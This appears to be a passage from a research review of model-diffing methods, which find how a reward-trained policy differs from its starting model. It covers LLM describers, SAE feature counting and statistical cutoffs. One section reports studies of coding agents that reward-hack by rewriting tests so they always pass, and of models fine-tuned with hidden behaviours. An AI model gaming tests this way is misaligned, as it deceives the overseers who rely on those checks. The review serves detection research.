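An answer counted only if it had the same meaning as the planted difference. When near misses also counted, the figures in the top row became 53% and 43%. On real problems, with an older GPT-3 model as proposer, the researchers rated 79% of hypotheses as relevant when the prompt stated a goal and 52% when it did not. A goal helps less when someone is looking for an unknown exploit, because they cannot say in advance what to look for. A goal such as "find signs of flattery" would probably turn up more flattery but fewer unexpected differences.

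D5 produced 3,296 discoveries from 675 real problems. The researchers picked 21 that were relevant and looked likely to pass, spent about $1,500 on crowdworkers to test them on held-out texts, and kept 13. Because they picked promising ones, the pass rate can't be used to estimate how many of the 3,296 are true. For all 13, the automatic score, V′, was higher than the human score, V, averaging 0.29 against 0.12. Some of the gap may come from unsure crowdworkers, whose middling ratings lower V. The two scores ranked the discoveries in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.71, so V′ was more useful for choosing between hypotheses than for measuring the size of a shift.

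Zhong, Zhang and colleagues list other limits. The system repeated itself, for instance reporting rude staff twice in different words. Crowdworkers could not judge claims that required specialist knowledge, such as whether a report of drug use mentions psychedelics. A valid difference between two collections also does not show what caused it.

### Sixty guesses at once

If all 60 hypotheses are false, about three will pass a cutoff of p = 0.05 by chance, and an average of 0.06 will pass D5's cutoff of 0.001. D5 also looked for properties more common in collection B, which doubles both figures. Across 675 problems, that comes to 81,000 tests, and about 81 would pass the stricter cutoff even if every hypothesis were false.

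A very strict cutoff also discards shifts that are real but small. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a compromise that sets the cutoff according to how many hypotheses have small p-values. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th with a limit of q · k/m, and keeps every hypothesis up to the last one whose p-value falls below its limit. On average, at most a share q of the kept hypotheses will be false. The D5 paper applied the procedure to its 21 human-tested discoveries with q = 10%. The limit is 0.005 for the smallest p-value, 0.057 for the twelfth and 0.062 for the thirteenth. The thirteenth discovery's published p-value is 0.070, so a strict application seems to keep 12, not 13.

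No cutoff helps if the test uses the same outputs that suggested the hypothesis. Suppose 10% of both models' answers contain a rhetorical question, and a prompt shows the describer 25 answers from each. In about 1 in 20 such prompts, at least four more of the policy's answers than the starting model's will contain one by chance. Answers have dozens of properties like this, so nearly every prompt will contain some chance difference for the describer to report. A test on the same 50 answers would confirm that difference with a validity of at least 0.16, but on new answers the validity would be close to zero.

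D5 made a mild version of this mistake in its automatic filter, which computed V′ on the same half of the texts that supplied the prompts. The harm is small because that half contained thousands of texts and the prompts used only a few hundred. It would be serious for someone with only 100 answers from each model.

Testing on held-out outputs doesn't protect against a judge that is consistently wrong. If a judge counts every polite phrase as an apology and the policy has only become more polite, "apologizes more" will pass with a tiny p-value. The D5 researchers warned their crowdworkers about a similar error, counting the review "Really love the flight!!" as mentioning a good breakfast.

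### Paired answers and a panel of judges

When two language models answer the same prompts, a judge can compare each pair of answers. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) describes each difference as an axis with a low and a high end, such as "formal" to "friendly". The judge then only has to decide which answer is friendlier, not whether either is friendly enough to be called "friendly".

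GPT-4o read five prompts at a time with both models' answers, proposed the axes, and then merged those that overlapped. Two cheaper models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B, each judged every pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. A judge gave a score of 1 if the first model's answer was higher on the axis, −1 if it was lower, and 0 if the axis did not apply, the answers were about equal, or the choice changed with the order. VibeCheck averaged the two judges' scores and rounded halves away from zero, so a 1 from one judge and a 0 from the other became a 1.

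An axis then had to pass two filters. The first required the judges to agree with each other, which Dunlap and colleagues measured by Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

They dropped any axis with κ below 0.2. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, a κ of 0.2 means the judges agreed on 60% of pairs, which is not a demanding standard.

The second filter dropped any axis whose separability, the average score over all pairs, was below 0.05. The main experiment used 839 pairs for this step. With that many pairs and no ties, an axis that truly favoured neither model would exceed 0.05 in one direction or the other about 15% of the time. Separability also combines how often an axis applies with how reliably it points to one model when it does apply. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports these separately, as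 frequency and accuracy.

VibeCheck next trained a simple classifier to predict from the axis scores which model wrote which answer. It sent the pairs that the classifier got wrong back to GPT-4o, along with the current list of axes, and asked for differences not yet on the list. This focuses GPT-4o on the pairs that the current axes fail to explain.

The main experiment compared Llama-3-70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus in conversations where users had voted for the better answer. The axes identified the model correctly in 69% of new pairs after one round and in 80% after three. Llama was friendlier and funnier, used more bold and italic type, and commented less on ethics. Dunlap and colleagues also had GPT-4o write ten axes without seeing any answers, and these reached 72%.

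The axes predicted the users' votes with only 61% accuracy, and the ten axes written in advance did just as well. Reading the answers therefore helped VibeCheck tell the models apart but did not help it predict what people liked. Preferences also depended on the task, with users liking humour in writing tasks and disliking it in science and programming. A policy that jokes everywhere could therefore be better on some prompts and worse on others.

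VibeCheck's results on other tasks look stronger:

| Answers compared | Identifying the model | Predicting the preference | Who supplied the preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 80% | 61% | People |
| News summaries | 71% | 61% | Language models |
| Mathematics solutions | 97% | 73% | Language models |
| Image captions | 99% | 89% | Language models |

The two highest preference figures measure how well axes scored by language models predict other language models' choices. In the mathematics test, GPT-4o was one of the two models compared and also one of the two that supplied the preferences.

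Human votes also have flaws. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied votes on chatbots that search the web. Citations that supported a claim were associated with more votes (coefficient 0.285), but irrelevant citations had almost as strong an association (0.273). An axis such as "cites more sources" could therefore predict people's choices without showing whether the sources were useful.

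Dunlap and colleagues also compared VibeCheck with human readers. In an earlier project, 200 annotators had each read 100 to 200 sets of answers by people and by GPT-3.5 and noted the differences. VibeCheck found most of the differences on the resulting list, though some of the matches are loose. For example, the researchers paired "cautious to give advice" with "shows less bias and harmful information".

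VibeCheck missed two differences that the annotators had noticed. GPT-3.5 sometimes fabricated facts, and it stuck to the literal question where people inferred what the asker wanted. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o overlooked these because they are weaknesses of GPT models generally. A fabricated fact is also hard to find by comparing two texts, because someone has to know or look up the truth. VibeCheck's judges were also weak at judging accuracy. When asked which of two answers about a parabola that opens to the left was more accurate, GPT-4o-mini chose the one that said it opens downwards.

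### One pair of answers from start to finish

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg. The starting model replies, "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a firm one." The policy replies, "Great question! Boil it for seven minutes for a soft yolk or ten for a firm one. Sorry if that's more than you needed! Let me know if you'd like other recipes." This pair and the figures below are invented.

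The researcher has both models' answers to 420 prompts. She shows the describer 20 pairs, including the egg pair, and holds out the other 400. The describer proposes that the policy praises the question, offers further help, apologizes, and is wordier. All four are true of the egg pair, but the describer used that pair to propose them, so it cannot count as evidence.

The first three hypotheses are true or false of a single answer, so a judge checks them on each held-out answer separately. The fourth, about which answer is wordier, requires comparing two answers. On the egg pair, suppose one judge chooses the policy's answer as wordier in both orders, which scores 1, and a second judge chooses whichever answer comes first, which scores 0. The average is ½, which rounds to 1. Over the 400 held-out pairs, the policy's answer is wordier in 240, the starting model's is wordier in 100, and 60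 have no verdict, so the separability is (240 − 100)/400, or 0.35.

| Hypothesis | Policy | Starting model | Size of shift | p-value | Limit at q = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is wordier | 240 pairs | 100 pairs | 0.35 | below 0.001 | 0.0125 |
| Praises the question | 30% | 5% | 0.25 | below 0.001 | 0.025 |
| Offers further help | 14% | 10% | 0.04 | 0.041 | 0.0375 |
| Apologizes | 11% | 9% | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

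The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps the first two differences. "Offers further help" would have passed an ordinary cutoff of 0.05 but narrowly misses the procedure's stricter limit. The researcher could test it again on more prompts. The apology in the egg answer was probably due to chance.

She then uses wordiness and praise to guess which model wrote each answer. Suppose the guesses fail mostly on requests for computer code, where the policy neither praises the question nor writes longer answers. She gives those pairs to the describer, which proposes that the policy adds a comment to every line of code. She then has to test this new hypothesis on pairs the describer has not seen.

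### Comparing a model with its own modified copy

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) applies the same design to a model before and after a change. This is close to comparing a reward-trained model with its starting model, but none of the changes it tests is reward training.

Their system sorts prompts into groups by subject. For each group, GPT-5 reads about 20 answers from each of the original and modified models and writes one hypothesis about how they differ. A cheaper model then reads the hypothesis and a single unlabelled answer to a held-out prompt, and rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the original model. The AUC summarizes these ratings as the probability that a random answer from the original model gets a higher rating than one from the modified model. An AUC of 0.5 means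 the ratings are no better than guessing. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among accepted hypotheses to 5%. The whole process costs about $0.09 per hypothesis.

In the first test, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had hidden instructions to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Buddhist or a narcissist. The system identified the persona at least once in every run, with four runs for each of 36 personas. On average, it identified the persona from 65% of the prompt groups on unrelated topics. The figure was only 10% for the persona opposed to LGBTQ rights, probably because Gemini tended not to adopt it.

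They then examined three real changes with 135 groups of prompts about opinions and personality. Training a Llama model on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning produced 108 hypotheses that passed, and editing ten facts in another Llama model produced 41. Making a third model forget Harry Potter produced none. This is some evidence that the system does not report differences that don't exist, though comparing two samples from one unchanged model would be a cleaner test. A describer can find only the differences that its prompts bring out. When the prompts instead asked for sentence completions, 10 of 50 hypotheses about the third model passed. That model tended to leave blanks or give vague answers.

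The edited model kept drifting into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the USSR, a difference nobody would have thought to look for. This was apparently because one of the ten edits had changed a man's place of death to Tirana, the Albanian capital.

A hypothesis that passes may still be partly wrong. GPT-5 often put several claims in one hypothesis, and the judge could succeed by using one of them even if another was false. The 2022 system avoided this by ending each hypothesis at the first comma. The number of hypotheses that pass also depends on the judge. For the model with edited facts, an average of 29 hypotheses per prompt set passed with a Qwen model as judge, compared with 14 with a Gemini model and 17 with GPT-5-nano.

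Anyone using this system on a reward-trained policy would need to change two settings. The researchers prompt GPT-5 to focus on content more than style or formatting, and they cut answers off at 112 tokens. These choices would hide much of the padding, layout and closing pleasantries that reward training tends to produce.

### Spotting reward hacks side by side

Comparison might also help a judge recognize an exploit, not just a difference. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested this with 517 records of coding agents at work. The agent cheats in 268 of them, for example by rewriting a test so that it always passes, and is honest in the rest. Claude Code wrote the records and three software engineers checked them, so the hacks did not arise in real training.

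GPT-5.2 had an F1 score, which accounts for both missed hacks and false alarms, of 45% when it judged records one at a time and 63% when it saw them in groups. Claude Opus 4.5 gained the most from seeing ten records together, improving by 34 points. When it saw only one record at a time, it raised no false alarms but missed most of the hacks.

Judges also became better at naming the type of hack as the group grew, mainly from one record to five, and did best when 90% of the records were honest. By contrast, most outputs from a heavily overoptimized policy would contain the exploit. Adding the starting model's outputs to the group should help, because the judge could then see what ordinary answers look like.

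Subtle hacks remained hard to identify even with side-by-side reading. Averaged over the group sizes, the models scored between 0.6 and 0.95 at naming mechanical tricks such as altered tests, but between 0 and 0.4 on hacks that depend on intent or context, such as leaked information. Deshpande and colleagues read some of the failures and found that judges excused a hack when the user in the record had accepted the result or when the agent had admitted to a shortcut.

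Records sometimes lack the evidence a language model needs to judge them. *BenchShield* (2026) describes a test in which a language model judged 40 hacked and 40 honest records one at a time. It was right only 36% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The records included what the agent had tried but not whether the attempt had affected its score, and comparing more records of the same kind would not supply that information.

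*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to comparing a policy with its starting model. It tested detectors on outputs from successive steps of six training runs in which the reward came from lists of written criteria. General-purpose Claude Code agents often recognized that hacking had occurred but misjudged when it began. Some reacted too early to superficial signs, and others noticed only after the shortcut had become dominant. A detector built for the task identified the start most accurately.

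## Does a language model find more than counts of learned text features?

A language model describing the differences reads a few answers at a time, so it may pass over a habit that is common but dull. Counting words avoids that problem but can miss a habit that takes many different wordings. A third method checks every answer for tens of thousands of properties and counts how often each appears. The properties come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a kind of network that researchers developed to study the inside of language models.

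### What a sparse autoencoder does

When a language model reads a text, it represents each token internally as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. The individual numbers rarely mean anything on their own. An SAE translates this list into a longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any given token. If x is the activation, the SAE computes the features a and then tries to rebuild x from them:

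a = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂a + b₂

The function σ turns weak values into zeros, and training sets the weights W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂. As Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, training commonly minimizes the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Ω(a)

The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second is a penalty for having many active features, and λ sets its weight.

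Researchers don't specify which features the SAE learns. Because it can use only a few at a time, each one tends to represent a pattern that recurs in text, such as mentions of dogs. To name a feature, researchers show a language model some passages where the feature is active and some where it isn't, and ask what distinguishes them.

A feature's name is therefore also a hypothesis, and Lamsiyah and colleagues consider it weakly supported until it predicts the feature's activity on new passages. They also describe two faults that affect counting. In "splitting", several features represent one concept. In "absorption", a specialized feature activates in place of a broader one on some of the text the broader one should cover. A feature for apologies might stay inactive on "sorry for the confusion" because a narrower feature activates instead, so an inactive feature does not show that a property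 is absent.

### Counting features with a reader model

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use an SAE to compare two collections of text from any source. They pass every text through a separate reader model and record which SAE features become active. This method requires only the text, whereas activation diffing requires access to the compared models' internals.

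Their reader model is Llama 3.3 70B, with an SAE of 65,536 features. For each answer, they record each feature's highest activation on any token, and count the feature as present if it was active at least once. They then subtract the share of one model's answers that contain the feature from the share of the other's. They keep the 200 features with the largest differences, excluding any with a difference of three percentage points or less. Gemini 2.5 Flash renames these features using ten active and ten inactive examples, then merges them into at most ten hypotheses. Finally, a judge checks every answer for each hypothesis.

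The three-point threshold makes splitting a practical problem. Suppose a policy's apology rate is 10 percentage points higher than the starting model's, and five features share the apologies equally. Each feature's rate then differs by only two points, so none meets the threshold.

An SAE also misses a difference if none of its features represents it. Jiang and colleagues repeated some tests with a small reader model, Gemma 2 2B, and an SAE of about 16,000 features. This SAE missed some Croatian texts they had planted in a collection, probably because it had no feature with "Croatian" or "Slavic" in its name. Even the large SAE had names for only 61,521 of its features. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this may be because Goodfire, which released it, had removed many features related to harmful content. That would be a serious gap for anyone looking for harmful outputs.

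### The first comparison with language models

Jiang and colleagues first tested the method on known differences. They had GPT-4o rewrite chatbot answers in 13 tones, such as "friendly and personable", and compared each set with the originals. They also compared film descriptions from one genre with those from others. GPT-5 scored how well the five features with the largest differences matched the known difference, giving 1 for the same meaning and 0.5 for a related one. The features averaged 0.80 on tones and 0.75 on films. When GPT-5 was asked to describe the main difference in a sentence, its answers averaged 0.78 on tones and 0.90 on films.

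Some features reflected the difference only indirectly. The top feature for an "organized" tone was about transitions between questions and answers in educational material. The top feature for an "imaginative" tone was about groups gathering to tell stories, and GPT-5 scored it as unrelated.

They then tested the feature method on real models against two language-model baselines. In both baselines, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences between answers to the same prompt. One baseline summarized these lists and the other clustered them. On average, the feature method's hypotheses had larger differences in frequency than the baselines' hypotheses. But this measure favours the feature method, because it selects features by how much their frequency differs.

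Precise wording seems to explain part of the feature method's advantage. In a comparison of Gemini 2.5 Pro with nine other models, the feature method produced the hypothesis that Gemini's answers open with phrases such as "Of course!" or "Certainly!". A judge found that the share of answers with such openings was 50.9 percentage points higher for Gemini than for the next model. The clustering baseline's hypothesis was "conversational, engaging, and often reassuring or appreciative opening remarks", and the gap was only 13.1 points. The two hypotheses probably describe the same habit, but the first gives the judge something more definite to look for.

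LLaVA-Next, which can also process images, was fine-tuned from the language model Vicuna-7B, so comparing these two was the closest case to comparing a policy with its starting model. The feature method found that LLaVA-Next inserted stray words such as "everybody" and "nobody" into its answers. The summarizing baseline reported flawed reasoning, factual errors and a more informal tone. An overoptimized policy could have both kinds of fault, so neither list alone would be enough to describe it.

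The feature method did better when there were many models to compare. With only two, it produced about as many hypotheses that passed the judge's check as the baselines did, and its hypotheses together covered the same share of answers as theirs or slightly less. Its cost advantage was also smaller, as these totals for generating hypotheses show.

| Comparison | Features | Language model, summaries | Language model, clusters |
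|---|---|---|---|
| One model against nine others | 3.5 million tokens | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| LLaVA-Next against Vicuna | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| Gemini with and without an added instruction | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

The savings grow with the number of models because the reader model processes each answer only once, and its features can be reused in every later comparison. This would suit a training run with many saved checkpoints. Jiang and colleagues made a similar comparison of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, and kept only the features that became more common with every release. They found, for example, that models from GPT-4.1 onwards began to end answers with personalized offers of further help. The same filter could pick out habits that become steadily more common during reward training.

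### A head-to-head test

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues compared the two methods in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They collected two models' answers to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, and gave the same answers to both methods. They set aside the answers to another 500 prompts for testing.

Their language-model method has four steps:

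1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each pair of answers and lists the differences, noting which model shows each property more strongly.
2. The program replaces the models' names with a placeholder, so that "Model A is wordier" and "Model B is wordier" look alike. It then embeds the notes and groups similar ones with HDBSCAN.
3. Gemini summarizes each cluster as one hypothesis that can be checked on new answers.
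4. The program restores the names and assigns the hypothesis to the model that most of the notes point to. If fewer than 65% of them point to the same model, it discards the cluster.

The 65% rule removes properties that both models show about equally, but small clusters can easily pass it by chance. If each note were equally likely to name either model, a cluster of ten notes would pass 34% of the time, because only seven notes need to name the same model. A cluster of 100 would pass less than 1% of the time. The method therefore still needs the 500 held-out pairs.

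Kempf and colleagues also changed the feature method. They gave the reader model the prompt along with the answer, because the meaning of "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the question was "Should I help my friend?" or "Should I hurt my friend?" They still counted only features active in the answer. They also raised the limit from 10 hypotheses to 40 to match the output of the language-model method more closely.

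### Frequency and accuracy

For each hypothesis and each held-out pair, a judge decides which answer shows the property more strongly, or chooses neither. It does not know which model the hypothesis names, and the program swaps the order of the answers at random. The verdict J is 1 if the judge picks the model that the hypothesis names, −1 if it picks the other, and 0 if it picks neither. Over n pairs,

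frequency = (number of pairs where J is 1 or −1) / n

accuracy = (number of pairs where J is 1) / (number of pairs where J is 1 or −1)

In these terms, VibeCheck's separability equals

frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

Kempf and colleagues show that very different hypotheses can get the same score. A hypothesis that applies to 10% of pairs and is always right scores 0.1 × (2 × 1 − 1) = 0.1. A hypothesis that applies to every pair and is right 55% of the time also scores 1 × (2 × 0.55 − 1) = 0.1.

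On 500 held-out pairs, the first hypothesis would be right on 50 pairs and wrong on none. The second would be right on 275 and wrong on 225. Two identical models would produce a split at least that uneven in about 3% of tests. The first hypothesis could describe an exploit that appears only on certain prompts, and the second could describe a slight increase in formality. Someone looking for flaws in a reward model would want to see the first before the second.

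Frequency still depends on the judge. Kempf and colleagues tell their judge to work through a list of tie-breakers before choosing "neither", so a hypothesis about degree, such as "more structured", will apply to most pairs. A frequency of 85% for such a hypothesis does not mean that 85% of answers have the property.

### Three pairs of models

Two of the three comparisons are between a fine-tuned model and its original, so they are before-and-after comparisons like the one between a reward-trained model and its starting model, but with a different kind of training. The third compares two releases of a commercial model. None of the three involves a policy deliberately overoptimized against a reward model. The table shows some of the hypotheses from the held-out test.

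| Models | Method | Hypothesis | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, risky advice | Language model | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
| | Features | Gives harmful or counter-intuitive advice, often with too much confidence | 96.5% | 17.2% |
| | Language model | Gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| | Language model | Makes up facts | 71.3% | 39.1% |
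| Gemma, female user | Language model | Gives much shorter answers | 97.3% | 83.0% |
| | Features | Gives shorter answers that stop right after the main point | 96.3% | 32.7% |
| Gemini, two releases | Language model | Uses tables to organize information | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| | Features | Uses more table symbols, such as pipes and hyphens | 95.7% | 9.2% |
| | Language model | Uses clear headings and sections | 70.0% | 87.4% |

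The first fine-tuned model was Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which earlier researchers had trained on risky financial advice so that it would give harmful advice more widely. Both methods found the harmful advice. The language model's description of it applied to only 17 of the 500 held-out pairs but was right on all of them. Its combined score would have been 0.034, below VibeCheck's cutoff of 0.05, so VibeCheck's filter would have discarded the most important finding.

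Only the language-model method found that the fine-tuned Qwen wrote far shorter answers, averaging 68.1 tokens against 495.8. The feature method records whether a feature appears anywhere in an answer, so it does not measure length directly. It detected shorter answers in the second comparison, apparently through a feature associated with the end of a message, but its hypothesis applied to far fewer pairs. Counting tokens would find the change in length with less computation than either method.

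The claim that Qwen makes up facts needs more caution, because Kempf and colleagues told the judge not to use knowledge from outside the texts. It could catch contradictions and claims that conflicted with the prompt, but it could not independently check facts.

The second fine-tuned model was Gemma-2-9b-it, which earlier researchers had trained to assume that the user is a woman without saying so. Neither method found this assumption, but both reported side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter answers and repetition. These differences were real, but someone who didn't already know about the assumption couldn't have told that anything was missing.

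In the third comparison, both methods found that a preview release of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable release. Kempf and colleagues confirmed this by searching for table syntax, which appeared in 0.7% of the stable release's answers and 13.9% of the preview's. Equations in LaTeX, a typesetting format for mathematics, rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. The feature method identified the increase in mathematical notation directly, while the language-model method produced only the vaguer description that the stable release lacked advanced formatting.

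Hypotheses about the fine-tuned models averaged above 87% accuracy with both methods. Those about the two Gemini releases averaged only 63.4% with the language-model method and 72.3% with features. A lightly trained policy may differ from its starting model about as subtly as the two releases differ from each other. If so, more of the proposed differences will be weak.

Across the three comparisons, the methods had similar accuracy and frequency. They differed most clearly in abstraction, which three language models rated from 1 for single words or symbols to 5 for broad behaviour. The language-model method averaged between 3.8 and 4.3, and the feature method between 2.4 and 3.5. The judge also accepted more of the language-model method's hypotheses when it checked them on the answers they were drawn from.

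The same three models rated how interesting each hypothesis was, with instructions to mark down purely stylistic differences. The finding about tables got the lowest possible score. A tool that used these ratings to choose what to report would leave out much of what reward training does to layout and wording.

### Where the two models disagree on the next token

Kempf and colleagues also tried a method that starts from the models' probabilities. They had one of the Gemini releases write answers, fed each answer to both releases, and compared their predictions for every next token. The score at each position was

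KL / (H₁ + H₂)

where KL is the divergence between the two sets of predictions, estimated from the 20 likeliest tokens, and H₁ and H₂ are the entropies, which measure how uncertain each model is. If the divergence is 2 and the entropies add up to 0.2, the score is 10, but if they add up to 4, the score is only 0.5. The highest scores therefore go to positions where both models are confident and expect different tokens.

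At each of these "fork tokens", each release wrote 20 short continuations, and a language model described how the two sets differed. Nearly all the differences were in formatting. In one mathematics answer, the preview release began its formula with two dollar signs in all 20 continuations, while the stable release used one. In another answer, one release marked its headings with hash symbols and the other put them in bold.

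A developer has the probabilities of both the policy and its starting model, so this method would be easy to add. It shows exactly where an answer diverges from the starting model, which could help find a habit that starts with a fixed phrase. It may miss a gradual change in tone over several paragraphs, because the two models' probabilities may never differ much at any one point.

### Rare behaviours and the choice of prompts

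Kempf and colleagues investigated why both methods had missed that the fine-tuned Gemma assumed its user was female. Gemma did make this assumption when they asked "What should I wear to a wedding?", so the fine-tuning had worked. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts likely to bring it out. They drew 200 answers to each of these 57 prompts from both models. Fewer than 7% of each model's answers assumed a female user, and the two rates did not differ significantly. A further test on 513 well-suited prompts gave the same result. A better describer would not have helped, because the difference was barely present in the answers.

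The judge was unreliable here too. Two answers about packing for Morocco both advised modest clothing, "especially for women", but the judge labeled one as assuming a female user and the other as neutral.

Rare behaviours can also be missed, even when the prompts are suitable. If a policy does something in 0.1% of its answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 answers is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. The chance of seeing it at least twice is 26%, and the chance of seeing it ten times or more is practically zero. A single example will rarely form a cluster, and the feature method, with a threshold of three percentage points, needs a difference of about 30 answers in 1,000. Testing is just as hard, since the behaviour has only a 39% chance of appearing in 500 held-out answers. A 95% chance of at least one example requires about 3,000 answers, and 10,000 answers would contain ten examples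 on average.

Deliberate overtraining can help here, but other researchers work with the model's probabilities instead. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* proposes exaggerating the difference between two models to bring out behaviours that ordinary tests miss. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blend a model's predictions with those of a less safe variant. They needed only one-thirtieth of the usual number of samples to estimate how often Qwen 3 4B shows rare harmful behaviours. Their method measures how common a behaviour is, so someone has to suspect the behaviour first.

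Another remedy is to let the describer choose the prompts. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that sends prompts to two models, reads the answers and decides what to ask next, for up to ten rounds. It starts by assuming the models are identical and may report that it found no difference. Across 50 runs per pair of models, it found some specific differences. When asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always made the hero male and often named him Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the hero's gender and name. A fixed set of prompts would reveal this only if it contained several requests for such stories.

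Google DeepMind also planted behaviours that appeared only under certain conditions, such as replying in French to prompts of under 30 words. The agent was better at identifying the behaviour than the condition. In one run, the planted behaviour was using British spelling when the prompt had spelling mistakes. None of the 50 starting prompts had spelling mistakes, and the agent instead reported a difference in how the models answered "Are you Gemini?".

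The agent also missed Gemma's assumption that the user is female. Google DeepMind blames the test model, because the fine-tuning had changed Gemma in more obvious ways. That explains why those differences came up first, but the question about a wedding does bring out the assumption, so an agent that asked more questions like it might have found the assumption too.

Learned text features can help find habits that depend on the prompt. Jiang and colleagues looked for features of prompts that tend to occur with particular features of answers. In data used to fine-tune Tülu 3, mathematics prompts often went with answers containing "I hope it is correct", a pattern the language-model baseline missed. Tülu 3 learned to use the phrase, mostly on problems with several parts and a named character, but also on some programming questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never used it.

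### Choosing a method

When there is only one policy to compare with its starting model, the language-model method is the better first choice for finding changes in length, tone or the kind of advice given, because its hypotheses describe whole answers. The feature method is better for finding stray words, symbols and fixed phrases, and it is much cheaper when there are many checkpoints to compare. Kempf and colleagues suggest using features to detect differences and a language model to describe the broader pattern. None of these studies tested that combination on a reward-trained policy.

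Frequency and accuracy are measured only for the hypotheses a method proposes, so they can't show how many real differences it missed. Tests with planted differences can partly show this. In the persona tests by Pope and colleagues, the method missed the planted persona about a third of the time when it used a single group of prompts on an unrelated topic. An exploit that appears only in replies to one kind of request would be harder to find than a persona, which affects nearly every answer. A more relevant test would plant several exploits of known frequency in a reward model, train a policy until it uses them, and count how many each method reports.

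## How well are shifts in length, formatting, flattery and hedging found?

Without a test of that kind, the best evidence concerns four shifts that people already expect from reward training: longer answers, heavier formatting, more flattery, and a change in how often the model hedges. Researchers have measured each directly, so one can compare a describer's likely report with the result of a count or a purpose-built test.

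Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured what five reward models favour. Four are recent models, three from the company Skywork and one from the research institute AllenAI. They rank near the top of RewardBench 2, a test of choosing the best response, with scores between 70% and 89%. The fifth, built on the older language model DeBERTa, scored 26%. Fein and colleagues did not train any policies, so their results show which way training would push a policy but not how the trained policy would behave.

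### Length

Concern about length dates back at least to *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), which studied how response length and reward are related in RLHF. To isolate length, Fein and colleagues used school mathematics problems, because padding a correct solution leaves it correct. For each problem they collected a wrong solution (184 words on average), a correct one of similar length (171 words), and a wordier version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often whether the correct solution is short or long.

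| Reward model | Chose the short correct solution | Chose the long correct solution | Correlation of reward with length, mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 |

DeBERTa could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were about equally long, but it usually chose the correct one when that one was much longer. The four recent models did the opposite. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. Some of the penalty on long solutions may instead come from clumsy writing, since a fairly small language model wrote the long versions.

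All five models gave higher rewards to longer responses on RewardBench 2 (last column), which seems to contradict this. But those correlations mix many prompts, and some prompts call for longer answers than others. When Fein and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt in another collection, the correlation between length and reward had an average absolute value of only 0.10. This smaller figure is the better guide to what training would do, because training can change a policy's answers but not the prompts.

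*Helping or Herding?* found that trained policies' summaries doubled in length under one reward and became shorter under another. Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, compared three versions of Llama-7B: the raw model, a fine-tuned version, and a policy trained from that version with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning roughly tripled the length of the raw model's outputs, and reinforcement learning lengthened them further. Comparing the policy with the raw model would therefore have overstated the effect of reward training on length.

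A token count doesn't show whether extra words are padding. In one of their examples, the prompt asked what type of soil suits a cactus, and the starting model answered in 35 words, covering drainage, acidity and compost. The policy's answer began almost identically but ran to 85 words, adding advice on watering and sunlight. A cactus owner might well want that advice, although it doesn't answer the question. Fein and colleagues cite work by Hu and colleagues (2025) that explains the preference for long answers by separating how desirable a response is from how much information it contains. A practical way to apply this distinction would be to count the correct and relevant points in each answer as well as its tokens.

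Xu and Zubiaga also describe the policy's outputs as more repetitive, because the share of distinct word sequences fell from 0.24 to 0.18. But that share tends to fall as texts get longer, since common sequences such as "it should also" recur. Cutting both models' answers to the same length before counting would remove this effect. Their second measure, the average similarity in meaning between outputs, fell from 0.09 to 0.07 after reinforcement learning, which suggests slightly more variety.

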